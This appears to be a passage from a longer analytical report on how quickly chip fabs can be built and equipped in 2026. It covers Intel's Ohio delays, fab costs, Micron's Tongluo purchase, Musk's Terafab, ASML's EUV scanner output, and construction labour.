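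Construction of Intel's Ohio fab has stayed slow. Intel installed the first major roof or floor truss in October 2026, four years after breaking ground, according to Asianet Newsable's *Intel's $28B Ohio Chip Project Hits Construction Milestone After Years Of Delays*. TSMC opened its whole Kumamoto building in less than half that time.

The reason is that Intel lacks customers. Demand for chips is so high that TSMC can't make enough of them, but most of Intel's manufacturing is still for Intel itself. John Vinh, an analyst at KeyBanc Capital Markets, says in WVXU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026) that Intel's previous chief executive was much less careful about adding capacity before customers had committed to it. New Albany's mayor also says Intel needs customers to keep the project moving at a good pace.

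Samsung also delayed a fab in Texas to 2025, in its case because it hadn't received its CHIPS Act money, according to Tom's Hardware. Such projects are poor evidence of how long construction takes. If Intel had built its Ohio fab as fast as TSMC built its first Arizona fab, it would have reached volume production in the spring of 2026. The four to five years of delay beyond that are mostly Intel's choice, and faster construction wouldn't have prevented them.

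## What does a fab cost, and how much time can money buy?

A leading-edge fab in the United States costs more than $20 billion, mostly for tools. Intel slowed construction of its Ohio fabs to save money, but a company can also spend more to open a fab sooner. In an ordinary year this gains little, because the extra months of output are worth about as much as they cost. In a shortage, those months can be worth ten times as much.

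### Building and tools

TSMC plans to spend $22.6 billion on a fab in Brazos County, Texas, The Korea Times reports. The company also plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona on 12 fabs and packaging plants and a research centre, or about $20 billion each. A company without its own manufacturing process has to pay for that as well as the fab. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says building his own 'TeraFab' chip fab may be the* puts the cost of developing a leading-edge process at billions of dollars, and the cost of a fab that uses it to make 20,000 wafers a month at tens of billions.

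Tools account for over 80% of the cost of a fab, according to Exyte, and their price is about the same everywhere, so expensive construction raises the total relatively little. Exyte has estimated both that construction costs "at least 50 percent" more in the West than in Asia and that it costs twice as much. The table applies both estimates to a fab that would cost $20 billion in Asia.

| | Asia | West, construction costs 50% more | West, construction costs twice as much |
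|---|---|---|---|
| Building | $4 billion | $6 billion | $8 billion |
| Tools | $16 billion | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Total | $20 billion | $22 billion | $24 billion |
| Difference from Asia | – | 10% | 20% |

Exyte says the total investment is about 20% higher in the West, which matches the last column. In that column, tools make up only two thirds of the cost.

If the owner of the $24 billion fab paid 25% more for the building to get it sooner, the fab's total cost would rise by only 8%.

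### Paying to finish sooner

Project planners compare ways of saving time by their cost slope, which is the extra cost divided by the time saved. If night shifts add $300 million to the cost of a shell and finish it three months sooner, the slope is $100 million a month. Planners start with the option that has the lowest slope, but only among tasks on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that have to follow one another, because speeding up any other task doesn't make the fab open sooner.

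Suppose the shell takes 12 months and the cleanroom another six, while the tools arrive 16 months after construction starts. Technicians can begin installing them in month 18. The owner has three ways to save time:

- shorten the work on the shell, for $40 million a month
- shorten the work on the cleanroom, for $60 million a month
- get the tools sooner, for $100 million a month

Finishing the shell two months sooner costs $80 million and lets tool installation start in month 16. A third month costs $140 million because the tools must also arrive sooner. Paying for faster tool delivery first would have added two months to the wait for a building.

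On real projects, extra crews also get in each other's way and tired workers make mistakes, so each further month saved tends to cost more than the last.

Builders can save some time much more cheaply. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* describes a project that finished eight weeks sooner after its managers improved how they tracked the work, mainly with a shared digital "control tower" that showed progress and risks across the site. This suggests that poor coordination had been delaying the project, and that more workers would not have fixed the problem.

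### What a month is worth

A large fab takes about 35 million hours of construction work. Suppose each hour costs $100, and the owner moves half of them to nights and weekends at 50% more per hour. This adds $875 million to the cost of construction. If the fab then opens six months sooner, each month saved costs about $146 million.

The value of a month depends on what the fab makes and when. For example, Micron's revenue has risen sharply in a year. The American company makes DRAM, the working memory of computers, including high-bandwidth memory. Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* (2026) gives its revenue as $37.4 billion for all of its 2025 financial year and $54.2 billion for just the last quarter of 2026, when 87% of revenue was left after production costs.

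Micron is also equipping a fab at Tongluo, Taiwan. The market researcher TrendForce expects the fab's first phase to add more than 10% to Micron's capacity, according to Evertiq's *Micron's PSMC acquisition could support DRAM supply from 2027* (2026). The table therefore uses a tenth of Micron's gross profit (revenue minus production costs) as the value of a month of output. The 40% margin for 2025 and the 8% annual interest rate are assumptions.

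| | Amount for one month |
|---|---|
| Price of opening a month sooner | $146 million |
| Interest on $16 billion of idle tools | $107 million |
| Gross profit at 2025 prices | $125 million |
| Gross profit at late-2026 prices | $1,570 million |

The interest and the profit are two ways of measuring the cost of the same month's delay, so adding them would count the delay twice. If the tools would be just as useful a month later, the delay costs the interest on them. If newer tools will make them obsolete on the same date regardless of the delay, it costs a month's profit. Leading-edge fabs are closer to the second case, especially during a shortage, because the owner can't sell at shortage prices after it ends.

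At 2025 prices, the owner would pay $146 million to save a month worth $107 million to $125 million, so building at normal speed would be better. At late-2026 prices, the month is worth more than ten times its cost.

The 2026 figure is on the high side because Micron's revenue includes some flash memory and prices may fall before a new fab opens. Prices would fall sooner if every maker opened a fab early. But the extra shifts would still be worth paying for if the true value were a quarter of the 2026 figure.

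### Why companies still wait

A company that decides to build today has to guess what demand will be in three years or more. If it guesses too high, it owns a fab that it can't fill. The building will still be usable when demand recovers, but the tools become outdated. If $16 billion of tools stay useful for five years, leaving them idle for two wastes $6.4 billion of their value.

Memory makers are especially exposed to this, because high prices lead them all to expand at about the same time, so their new fabs open together. Demand can also collapse without warning. After the chip shortage of the early 2020s, sales of computers and phones fell, leaving makers with too much memory, and Micron's revenue roughly halved in its 2023 financial year.

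According to McKinsey, soon after Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022, several companies were slowing their spending because of the economic outlook, even though they expected strong demand later. Any cleanrooms they put off then could have been ready for the shortage of 2026.

A chipmaker may also earn more by not expanding. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron earned about 90% of the world's DRAM revenue at the end of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). If one of them raised its output by 5% and its prices fell by 5% as a result, it would have paid for new capacity without increasing its revenue.

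Chip buyers hesitate for similar reasons. Patel says that the AI company Anthropic signed fewer long-term computing contracts than OpenAI because its chief executive worried about going bankrupt if revenue grew more slowly than planned. When revenue then grew very fast, Anthropic had to use lower-quality providers and pay more for last-minute capacity. Fab owners rely on firm orders to judge how much to build, so buyers' caution makes fab owners more cautious too.

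### Empty buildings, deposits and subsidies

A chipmaker can reduce the risk by putting up the building early and installing the tools later, as with TSMC's second Arizona fab. In the $24 billion example, interest on the finished building is $53 million a month, compared with $160 million for the building and tools together.

Texas Instruments has also put up a building early in Sherman, Texas, where it broke ground in 2022. Bach reports in *Texas Instruments opens first semiconductor factory at massive Sherman site* that the second fab was largely in place when the first one opened, and that the company said it could start production there quickly if the market needed it. The third and fourth fabs depend on the economy. Texas Instruments' chips don't need EUV scanners, so it has a better chance of getting tools at short notice than a leading-edge manufacturer.

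Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte also advises companies to build ahead of demand, partly so that they don't all compete for the same workers. Exyte builds fabs, so it would benefit if companies took this advice.

Customers can take on some of the risk by paying in advance. Micron has signed 26 long-term agreements worth about $150 billion, under which customers must pay even if they don't take the chips, according to 鲍奕龙's *美光电话会* (2026). Customers have also committed $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits, which is more than the $27.4 billion Micron invested in its 2026 financial year. Micron's finance chief said these contracts let the company spend more on new fabs now, since new sites take so long to build.

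McKinsey mentions private investors as another source of money. One chip company formed a joint venture with a large asset manager, which put up capital in return for a share of the profits.

Governments share the cost too. TSMC obtained up to $6.6 billion in CHIPS Act grants and up to $5 billion in loans. In the example above, an American fab costs $4 billion more than an Asian one, so the grants would cover the difference for one or two fabs. TSMC has also told Texas officials that a property tax reduction would be a deciding factor for its planned fab there. Subsidies can influence where a company builds, but they don't speed up the work, and Intel and Samsung both seem to have held back while they waited for theirs.

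### The memory shortage of 2026

The memory shortage shows how slowly high prices produce new supply. As cloud companies bought more memory for AI, contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025. Evertiq reports that TrendForce forecast a further rise of 90–95% for the following quarter. If the forecast was right, prices nearly tripled in six months.

Worldwide DRAM revenue rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to more than $192.6 billion a year later, according to figures from Evertiq and MegaObzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* (2026). Much of the increase came from higher prices. In the last quarter of 2025, Samsung and SK Hynix shipped only a few per cent more memory than in the previous quarter, and Micron shipped about 4% less.

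This leaves buyers with less money for other equipment. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, when their total spending will be 50% higher. If so, the companies would spend about 9% less on everything else in 2027 than in 2026.

Slow construction isn't the only cause of the shortage. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that DRAM makers are restricting shipments and that industry sources expect supply from the leading ones to shrink by 30–50% for two or three quarters. Delays in building new fabs don't reduce the output of existing ones, so if the forecast is right, much of the drop must come from the makers' decisions about what to sell and to whom.

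Buying an existing site gave Micron a faster way to expand. In January 2026 it agreed to buy the Tongluo site from Taiwan's Powerchip (PSMC) for $1.8 billion, which did not include production tools. The site has about 300,000 square feet of finished cleanroom. Micron completed the purchase in March, started converting the cleanroom, and expects significant shipments from its 2028 financial year, which begins in September 2027 (Micron, 2026).

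Micron had also just broken ground in New York. The table compares the two projects with a new fab built at the average Taiwanese speed given in the previous section.

| Option | Start | Expected production | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the Tongluo cleanroom | January 2026 | Second half of 2027 | 18–23 months |
| Build a new fab in Taiwan (hypothetical) | January 2026 | November 2028 | 34 months |
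| Build a new fab in New York | January 2026 | 2030 | 4 to 5 years |

Buying the cleanroom probably saved Micron about a year compared with building one in Taiwan. At late-2026 prices, the $1.8 billion purchase would pay for itself in less than six weeks of full output, excluding the cost of tools.

Blocks and Files' *Micron buying Taiwan DRAM fab* (2026) calculates that Tongluo cost $6,000 per square foot of cleanroom, while New York will cost $41,667. The comparison is misleading because the New York figure presumably includes tools. If tools make up two thirds to 80% of it, the rest comes to $8,300 to $13,900 per square foot. Tongluo is still cheaper, but by a much smaller margin.

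This shortcut helps the buyer but doesn't add to the industry's cleanroom space, because the purchase only moved a cleanroom from Powerchip to Micron. The purchase should still increase the supply of advanced memory, since Powerchip makes older kinds. Companies can only take this shortcut while others have suitable cleanrooms to sell.

At the end of September 2026, Micron said it would raise its investment for the coming year, mostly for construction. Most of the extra money should make cleanrooms available sooner, but only from late 2028, three years after prices began to surge. Micron will then still have to install tools in them.

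Spending this much doesn't always keep a project moving. *Micron has paused a Taiwan cleanroom since October amid labor dispute* (Han, 2026) reports that Micron stopped work on another new cleanroom, in Taoyuan, in mid-October. The company introduced a profit-linked bonus, but by early November it hadn't settled with the union or set a restart date.

Meanwhile, the price rises are slowing. TrendForce forecasts increases of 10–15% for the last quarter of 2026, and no more than 5% a quarter in the second half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Prices would still be very high, but the forecast ends a year before Micron's accelerated cleanrooms begin to open. Micron's chief executive says he can't see when supply will catch up with demand. He may be right, but he also has a commercial reason to say so, because he wants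 customers to sign long contracts.

### Terafab

Terafab is Elon Musk's attempt to build a leading-edge fab much faster than TSMC does, with companies that have never run one. He raised the idea at Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, saying that suppliers couldn't make enough chips for Tesla's cars and robots. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk Floats 'Terafab' as Tesla's Next Big AI Chip Bet* (2025) reports that he wanted to start with 100,000 wafers a month and later make ten times as many. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned that advanced chip manufacturing is "extremely hard".

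Musk announced the project in March 2026 as a joint venture between Tesla, SpaceX and his AI company xAI. It aims to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power. That is about 50 times what the whole industry makes now, based on figures in Teslarati's *Space finally faced the people living next to its next Terafab mega-project*.

Intel joined the Terafab project in April and is due to supply its 14A process. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*, the site in Grimes County, Texas, would combine logic chips, memory, packaging and testing, which the companies expect to shorten production. Combining them would save shipping between plants, but the wafers would still spend months in the fab.

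The published costs differ so much because they cover different amounts of building:

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $16.8 billion | The first phase, as announced in August 2026 |
| $55 billion | The initial investment in SpaceX's filing with the county in May |
| $119 billion | The same filing, with later expansion |
| $1 trillion | A scenario for full capacity by the investment firm ARK |

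Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026) reports the filing's figures, and Asianet Newsable's *Tesla, SpaceX 'Coming Soon' Projects Are Finally Turning Real, Says Elon Musk* reports ARK's. Musk expects to spend tens of billions of dollars on equipment by early 2028 and probably more than $100 billion in the long run. Mynet's *Elon Musk, Terafab için tarih verdi* (2026) reports that Tesla and SpaceX haven't agreed how to split the cost.

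The first phase, at $16.8 billion, costs less than TSMC's single planned fab in Texas. If a fab that makes 25,000 wafers a month costs $24 billion, then Musk's original starting target of 100,000 a month would cost about $96 billion. The first phase's budget would cover less than a fifth of that.

Public money covers only a small part of the cost. Texas granted $30 million, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas*, and Jalopnik reports a state tax break of $1.66 billion. Grimes County also reduced the project's property tax in return for payments of $710 million over 35 years.

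Musk's companies are trying to save time. SpaceX plans to build its own gas power plants so it won't depend on a grid connection, and has applied to make concrete near the site. In April it began building a research fab in Austin, which lets engineers start working on the manufacturing process before the main fab exists. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026) reports that Musk says ASML and other suppliers have brought forward their deliveries, though he didn't directly answer an analyst who asked whether SpaceX had ordered EUV scanners.

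By late 2026, construction at the main site had reached the foundations. *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (Jin, 2026) describes drone pictures from September that show the first concrete footings. The data company Dodge counted the first phase as the largest non-residential building project to start in the United States in October, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). The official construction period began on 1 December and runs to the end of 2028. KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* reports that county officials were still reviewing permits at that point.

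It is also unclear who will run the fab. In October 2026 Musk confirmed he was talking to TSMC, then said his companies would build and operate Terafab themselves, though TSMC could rent part of it. About a week later, C.C. Wei said any fab TSMC used would have to "be run by TSMC", according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*.

TSMC would bring experience that Musk's companies lack. But Tom's Hardware's *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* notes that a fab equipped for Intel's 14A process would need different tool configurations, materials and tests to run a TSMC process. Changing partners could therefore force Terafab to revise its plans after the foundations have been laid.

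Musk hopes to make an SRAM test chip in Austin in May or June 2027 and to reach volume production in Texas in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called these dates "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on them, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*.

That leaves 13 to 19 months between the test chip and volume production. Rapidus, another newcomer using a process developed elsewhere, has allowed about 33 months between its first lot and mass production and has already missed a target for working SRAM. Terafab could move faster if Intel has 14A running well in its own fabs by then and helps transfer it, but the two companies haven't explained how they will work together.

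The building schedule is just as tight:

| Fab | Start of construction to volume production |
|---|---|
| TSMC's first Kumamoto fab, with an older process | 32 months |
| TSMC's first Arizona fab | 42–44 months |
| Terafab's target, counted from the September footings | 22–27 months |

Terafab would not reach volume production until May 2029 even if it were built as fast as the Kumamoto fab, where crews worked around the clock for an experienced owner. If it took as long as TSMC's first Arizona fab, the date would be spring 2030. Volume production in 2028 therefore looks unlikely, although Terafab could make some working chips by then.

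## How quickly can the equipment be supplied?

A chipmaker that ordered an EUV scanner in October 2026 would probably not receive it until 2028, because ASML had already sold nearly all its output for 2027. ASML plans to make about 30% more scanners each year, but its customers want more than that. AI could probably help most by speeding up existing scanners and shortening the assembly of new ones.

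### Buildings without tools

A fab needs every kind of tool to finish a wafer, so a single late scanner can leave a completed building and billions of dollars' worth of other tools idle. The scanner also can't be installed until the building is ready.

The Samsung engineer who argued that simulation can't replace trial wafers puts the lead time for an EUV scanner at 12 to 18 months, but the wait now looks longer. In July, finance chief Roger Dassen said in ASML's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that orders covered almost all of the company's planned 2027 output. If an order placed in October 2026 is delivered during 2028, the wait is 15 to 26 months. Technicians then need several more months to set up the scanner. Chief executive Christophe Fouquet said in ASML's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) that by October some customers wanted to order for 2029 and even 2030.

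Leading chips also need immersion scanners, which print the coarser layers by shining deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light through water. ASML makes about 130 of these a year and expects demand to exceed supply in 2027 and 2028. Etchers and deposition tools come from several competing companies and usually arrive sooner, although many took more than a year to arrive during the shortage of the early 2020s.

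In 2026, many chipmakers had too little cleanroom space for the tools they wanted, so they bought upgrades for their existing scanners to increase output without using more floor space. The shortage of scanners will matter more as new cleanrooms open in 2027 and 2028.

### Inside an EUV scanner

An EUV scanner costs $300 million to $400 million, and Patel calls it the most complicated machine that people make in any volume. It has four main parts:

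| Part | What it does | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Light source | Makes the EUV light | Cymer, an ASML company in San Diego |
| Optics | Carry the light to the mask and on to the wafer | Mainly Zeiss, in Germany |
| Reticle stage | Moves the mask, also known as a reticle | Connecticut |
| Wafer stage | Moves the wafer | Europe |

The source releases tiny droplets of tin and hits each one with a laser three times. The first two hits spread the droplet into the right shape, and the third makes it give off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

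Glass absorbs this light, so the scanner uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each scanner has about 18 mirrors, coated with many extremely thin layers, and a small flaw in a layer or in a mirror's curve spoils the image. Making 65 scanners a year requires about 1,170 mirrors. Patel calls the work quite artisanal because this is so few compared with ordinary mass production.

During an exposure, the two stages move in opposite directions while the light scans an area of 26 by 33 millimetres. They then move to the next area and repeat the scan, dozens of times per wafer. At ASML's rated speed of 230 wafers an hour, each wafer takes about 16 seconds. Each new layer has to line up with the ones below to within about 3 nanometres, so the error in any one moving part usually has to stay below 1 nanometre.

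ASML assembles and tests the scanner in the Netherlands, then takes it apart, flies it to the customer, rebuilds it in the fab and tests it again. The Samsung engineer estimates that assembly takes four to five months, or seven to nine including the work at the fab. That leaves roughly two to five months at the fab, which fits the four months Rapidus took from delivery to the first test exposures.

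The optics are probably the slowest part to supply. ASML expects to stop making an older EUV model around the end of 2026, despite strong demand for 3 nm chips, because it will have used up the Zeiss optics made for it. Shipments of immersion scanners were also low in the first half of 2026, because in 2025 ASML had told Zeiss to prepare for far fewer of them than customers turned out to want. ASML expected to make up the difference in the second half.

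### ASML's output and plans

ASML has expanded its plans quickly since Patel made his estimate in March 2026. The company's figures below cover its standard, or low-NA, EUV scanners. Numerical aperture (NA) measures how wide an angle of light the optics can collect. ASML also sells a few High-NA scanners, which print finer details.

| Year | Patel's estimate, March 2026 | ASML's plan, April 2026 | ASML's plan, October 2026 |
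|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 70 | At least 60 | About 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | At least 80 | About 85 |
| 2028 | – | – | About 110, still under study |
| 2030 | Slightly over 100 | – | Not announced |

The April figures come from ASML (2026), and the later ones from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), which also gives 44 scanners for 2025. These are all yearly totals. The Samsung engineer gives 65 as ASML's yearly output in one place and its quarterly output in another. The yearly figure is correct, since ASML sold 17 EUV scanners in the third quarter of 2026.

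Patel thought that ASML would make only slightly more than 100 scanners a year by 2030, even if its supply chain expanded very aggressively. ASML now hopes to pass that level in 2028, but hasn't promised to. Fouquet said in October that even two increases of 30% would not meet demand, and that the company was looking for ways to make more.

Counting scanners also understates the growth, because newer models are faster. Dassen said that the scanners ASML ships in 2027 will add about 45% more wafer capacity than those it ships in 2026, although their number will rise by only 30%.

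### How many gigawatts the scanners could support

AI companies often measure their computing capacity by the electric power it uses, in gigawatts. Patel worked out how many scanners it takes to make enough chips for one gigawatt, using Nvidia's Rubin generation as his example:

1. One gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers made with a 3 nm process. Each goes through an EUV scanner about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million exposures.
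2. It also needs about 6,000 wafers from a 5 nm process and 170,000 wafers of memory. These bring the total to about 2 million exposures.
3. A scanner that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time makes about 591,000 exposures a year.
4. Dividing 2 million by 591,000 gives 3.4 scanners, which Patel puts at about three and a half.

Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV scanners. Patel estimated that the output he expected from ASML would bring the total to about 700 by the end of the decade, enough to make 200 gigawatts of new AI chips a year if the scanners were used for nothing else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would require about a quarter of that capacity.

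Three and a half scanners cost about $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion. Even if scanners doubled in price and wore out after a year, that capacity would cost only 2.4% more. Buyers could therefore afford to pay ASML much more for faster delivery.

Patel left out improvements in scanner speed to keep the calculation simple, but they make a big difference. The table keeps his other assumptions and changes only the speed. ASML's figures come from its *Transcript video Q1 2026* (2026).

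| Wafers per hour | Basis | Scanners per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year from 700 scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | Patel's assumption | 3.4 | 207 |
| 150 | Twice Patel's assumption | 1.7 | 414 |
| 230 | Current model, as rated by ASML | 1.1 | 635 |
| 260 | Next model, due in 2027 | 1.0 | 717 |
| 330 | ASML's target for 2031 | 0.8 | 911 |

The true figure for 2030 is probably well below those in the bottom rows. Many of the 700 scanners will be older and slower. Rated speeds are also based on a certain dose of light, and a fab that needs a stronger dose to print clean patterns has to scan more slowly. If scanners run at a third of their rated speed, as Patel's 75 implies, even a fleet rated at 330 would support only about 300 gigawatts.

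But 75 may be too low for today's scanners. It is close to the speed implied by SemiAnalysis's old estimate of 15,000 3 nm wafers a month from ten scanners, and scanners have become faster since then. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, so the match isn't independent confirmation of his figure.

Other assumptions lower the result. SemiAnalysis originally expected 30 to 35 exposures for each 3 nm wafer, but Patel now uses 20. With 30, a gigawatt would need 4.3 scanners. Scanners shipped late in 2030 will also still be in pieces or in testing at the end of the year. The biggest reduction comes from demand for phone and computer chips, which are made with the same scanners. If half the scanners went to AI, Patel's 200 gigawatts would become 100, and Altman's target would take about half of that.

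### Slow work or late belief?

Patel gives two reasons why ASML doesn't build many more scanners. The first is that the work is slow and specialized. He guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people making these optics, and says nobody can train replacements quickly. The second is that ASML has more than ten thousand suppliers, many of which sell to it only through other companies, and a shortage at one of them can hold up a whole scanner.

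The other explanation is that suppliers haven't believed in the demand. Patel says that each company in the chain tends to build a little less than its customer asks for, and sometimes only half. Companies that remember earlier gluts have good reason to be careful. But if an AI company's order passed through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML to Zeiss, and each of these four cut it by 10%, Zeiss would prepare for only about 66% of the original demand.

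ASML's recent growth is good evidence for the second explanation. Its output of EUV scanners rose by almost half in 2026. Fouquet said the company could make both of the planned 30% increases in its existing cleanrooms. Dassen explained that ASML was moving prototypes and research machines out of its assembly bays, shortening the time each scanner spends in the bays, and drawing on earlier investments in parts with long lead times. None of this required a new invention, so ASML could have started sooner if it had expected the demand.

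The first explanation better accounts for what happens after suppliers are convinced. By October 2026, customers were asking for more scanners every day, according to Fouquet, and ASML still expected to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. When an analyst asked how long it takes to add capacity, Dassen said the 30% a year was a good guide. At that rate, output doubles in a little over two and a half years.

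Greater confidence in future demand could still raise that rate. Chipmakers now have long-term agreements with their own customers, which give them "quite unprecedented visibility" of future demand, according to ASML's *Transcript video Q2 2026* (2026). ASML has also negotiated higher prices with its main customers. These take full effect from 2028 and will give it more money to pay suppliers to build ahead of orders.

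### What AI could change

If the main problem is that suppliers are convinced of future demand too late, AI can help without doing any engineering. AI companies that earn a lot of money can sign firm contracts and pay deposits, which makes it safer for Zeiss and other suppliers to expand. The AI companies would have to commit early, because suppliers still need time to hire people and install equipment.

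If slow work is the main problem, AI could speed up assembly by planning the work better and finding the cause of a failed test sooner. The Samsung engineer estimates that assembly takes about four and a half months. By Little's law, that means ASML has around 24 scanners in assembly at once when it makes 65 a year. To make 110 a year with the same number of assembly bays, it would have to cut assembly time to 2.7 months. ASML is also freeing up bays, so it doesn't need to save quite that much time. But faster assembly only helps if the mirrors and other parts arrive faster too.

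Training is harder to speed up. An AI tutor could explain how to make a mirror and point out a trainee's mistakes, but the trainee would still need practice on real mirrors. AI might help more by redesigning parts to make them easier to produce, or to reduce how much technicians have to take the scanner apart before shipping it. Each change would need testing, first at ASML and then in a customer's fab. Although ASML's next model is similar to the current one, the company will ship only small quantities in 2027 and won't ship it in volume until 2028.

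Making scanners faster is the quickest way to add capacity because it doesn't require waiting for more mirrors or stages. ASML has raised the current model's speed from 220 to 230 wafers an hour, which on 100 scanners adds as much capacity as four or five new ones. By April 2026 ASML had also demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, twice as powerful as the present one, but it doesn't expect scanners to reach 330 wafers an hour until 2031. AI could shorten the design work in those five years, but ASML would still have to run the new source long enough to show that it is reliable.

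Speeding up existing scanners can matter more than building new ones because there are already so many. Suppose ASML reaches 110 scanners a year in 2028 and stays there. Chipmakers would have about 755 at the end of 2030. If AI doubled ASML's output in 2029 and 2030, they would have 975, or 29% more. Making all 755 scanners 29% faster would have the same effect without needing more cleanroom space.

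### Other ways to print a chip

High-NA scanners need only one exposure to print some patterns that otherwise take several. Intel already uses them for some of its processors, Samsung plans to use them in volume production from 2028, and TSMC plans to do so from around 2030. They won't do much to relieve the shortage soon, since they also come from ASML, which started developing them more than ten years ago.

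Chipmakers could also avoid EUV by making AI chips with older 7 nm processes, which can use DUV scanners that expose each fine layer several times. Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that Nvidia's 7 nm A100 does about a third as much arithmetic as the much newer B100 in the same number format. By that measure, an old fab could still make a useful AI chip.

Dylan Patel replied that the real gap is much larger because AI models run on many chips at once, and moving data between chips is far slower than moving it within one. In some tests, Nvidia's Blackwell chips are about 20 times as fast as their predecessor, Hopper, although he counts both as the same process generation. This partly supports his interviewer's idea, since most of that gain must come from better design. A new 7 nm chip could achieve some of the same gain, but not all of it, and it would use more power. Patel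 thinks companies might make such chips if they become desperate enough for computing power.

China has to rely on DUV because it can't buy EUV scanners. Patel expects China to make its own DUV scanners by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls that number "a shot in the dark". He also expects it to have working EUV scanners by then, but not to make many of them.

An AI might instead invent a different method of printing chips. Electron beams already write masks and don't need a mask to do it, but at the 12 hours per mask mentioned earlier, a single writer would need more than a month to print one layer on one wafer. A new method would have to be thousands of times faster and reliable enough to run all day in a fab. EUV worked in the laboratory in the early 2010s, and Patel says it took another five to seven years to reach mass production. A method that first worked in 2027 would have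 to reach mass production in about half that time to add any chips by 2030.

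## Could AI and robots shorten the building work?

AI that directed human crews well might have taken about a year off the four and a half years TSMC needed to open its first fab in Arizona. Capable robots could have saved several more months, but the wait for EUV scanners would then have determined the opening date. No such robots exist yet, and there is little evidence that AI speeds up building work.

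### Who builds and runs a fab

A large fab project can have around 10,000 people on site each day, according to Joycelyn Yue, who works with subcontractors at the construction company Skanska. Fortune (2023) reported that TSMC had 12,000 at its Arizona site in mid-2023. Most of these workers are tradespeople such as electricians, pipefitters, welders and carpenters. Electricians are especially hard to find because data centres need them too, and even experienced ones have to learn to work without contaminating a cleanroom.

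Installing the tools takes a smaller, more specialized group. According to an assessment of Intel's Arizona expansion published by NIST, the US standards agency, about 1,950 extra workers would install 7,700 tools in three fabs.

A fab needs far fewer people to run than to build. McKinsey's *New tactics for new talent* estimates that a leading-edge fab making 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month employs 1,100 to 1,350 engineers and 950 to 1,200 technicians.

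The technicians are quicker to train than the builders. The Samsung engineer cited earlier says training takes eight to ten weeks for entry-level jobs, up to a year for a certificate and two years for a full qualification. An American electrician usually spends four or five years as an apprentice.

Reports of a labour shortage often mix up these groups. The most quoted figure is a shortfall of up to 157,000 workers by 2030, from a study by McKinsey, the trade group SEMI and the National Science Foundation. The Los Angeles Times' *Chip worker shortage puts U.S. semiconductor boom on the brink* (2026) reports that the shortfall threatens to delay construction, but the figure seems to cover mainly the chip companies' own staff. McKinsey's *Strategies for building US semiconductor fabs* estimated that the United States needed 200,000 to 300,000 more skilled tradespeople for construction, but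 that estimate is several years old and includes battery plants and data centres. Exyte puts the need for fab construction workers alone at about 60,000 through the end of the decade.

Training programmes have begun to ease the shortage of technicians. Associated Press' *Community colleges rush to expand semiconductor training as labor shortage looms* (2026) reports that colleges are adding courses. The shortage of engineers has hardly improved, but engineers do much of their work on computers, so AI could reduce that shortage without robots.

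### How often has labour set the date?

Companies and officials have blamed labour for several American delays, though rarely for labour alone:

| Fab | Change in planned opening | Reasons that the company or officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first in Arizona | 2024 to 2025, though it then opened in late 2024 | Too few skilled workers to install tools |
| TSMC, second in Arizona | 2026 to 2027 or 2028 | Too few skilled workers, and uncertain government funding |
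| Micron, first in New York | 2028 to 2030 | Longer construction times and labour shortages |
| Intel, first in Ohio | 2025 to 2030 or 2031 | Saving money until customers commit |

The first case is the clearest, but Arizona's building unions disputed TSMC's account. According to Taipei Times (2023), they said they had worked all the hours TSMC asked for and that their members had been installing tools for Intel for 40 years. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since TSMC had a reason to blame local workers and the unions had a reason to object to foreign ones.

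TSMC seems to have been short of experienced workers more than of workers overall. Fortune reported that it was seeking visas for about 500 Taiwanese engineers, equivalent to about 4% of the number of people already on site. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) still lists labour as a challenge, alongside water supply, regulation and visa delays, and reports that more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers are nearing the end of three-year postings.

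Approvals determined when Micron could start building in New York. The county began its environmental review in July 2023, when Micron still planned to start building in 2024, according to documents on NIST's website. The federal government didn't approve the project's funding until 16 December 2025, about 29 months after the review began (NIST's *The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) and the CHIPS Act*). WRVO (2025) reported that Micron had said it would prepare the ground once its permits allowed.

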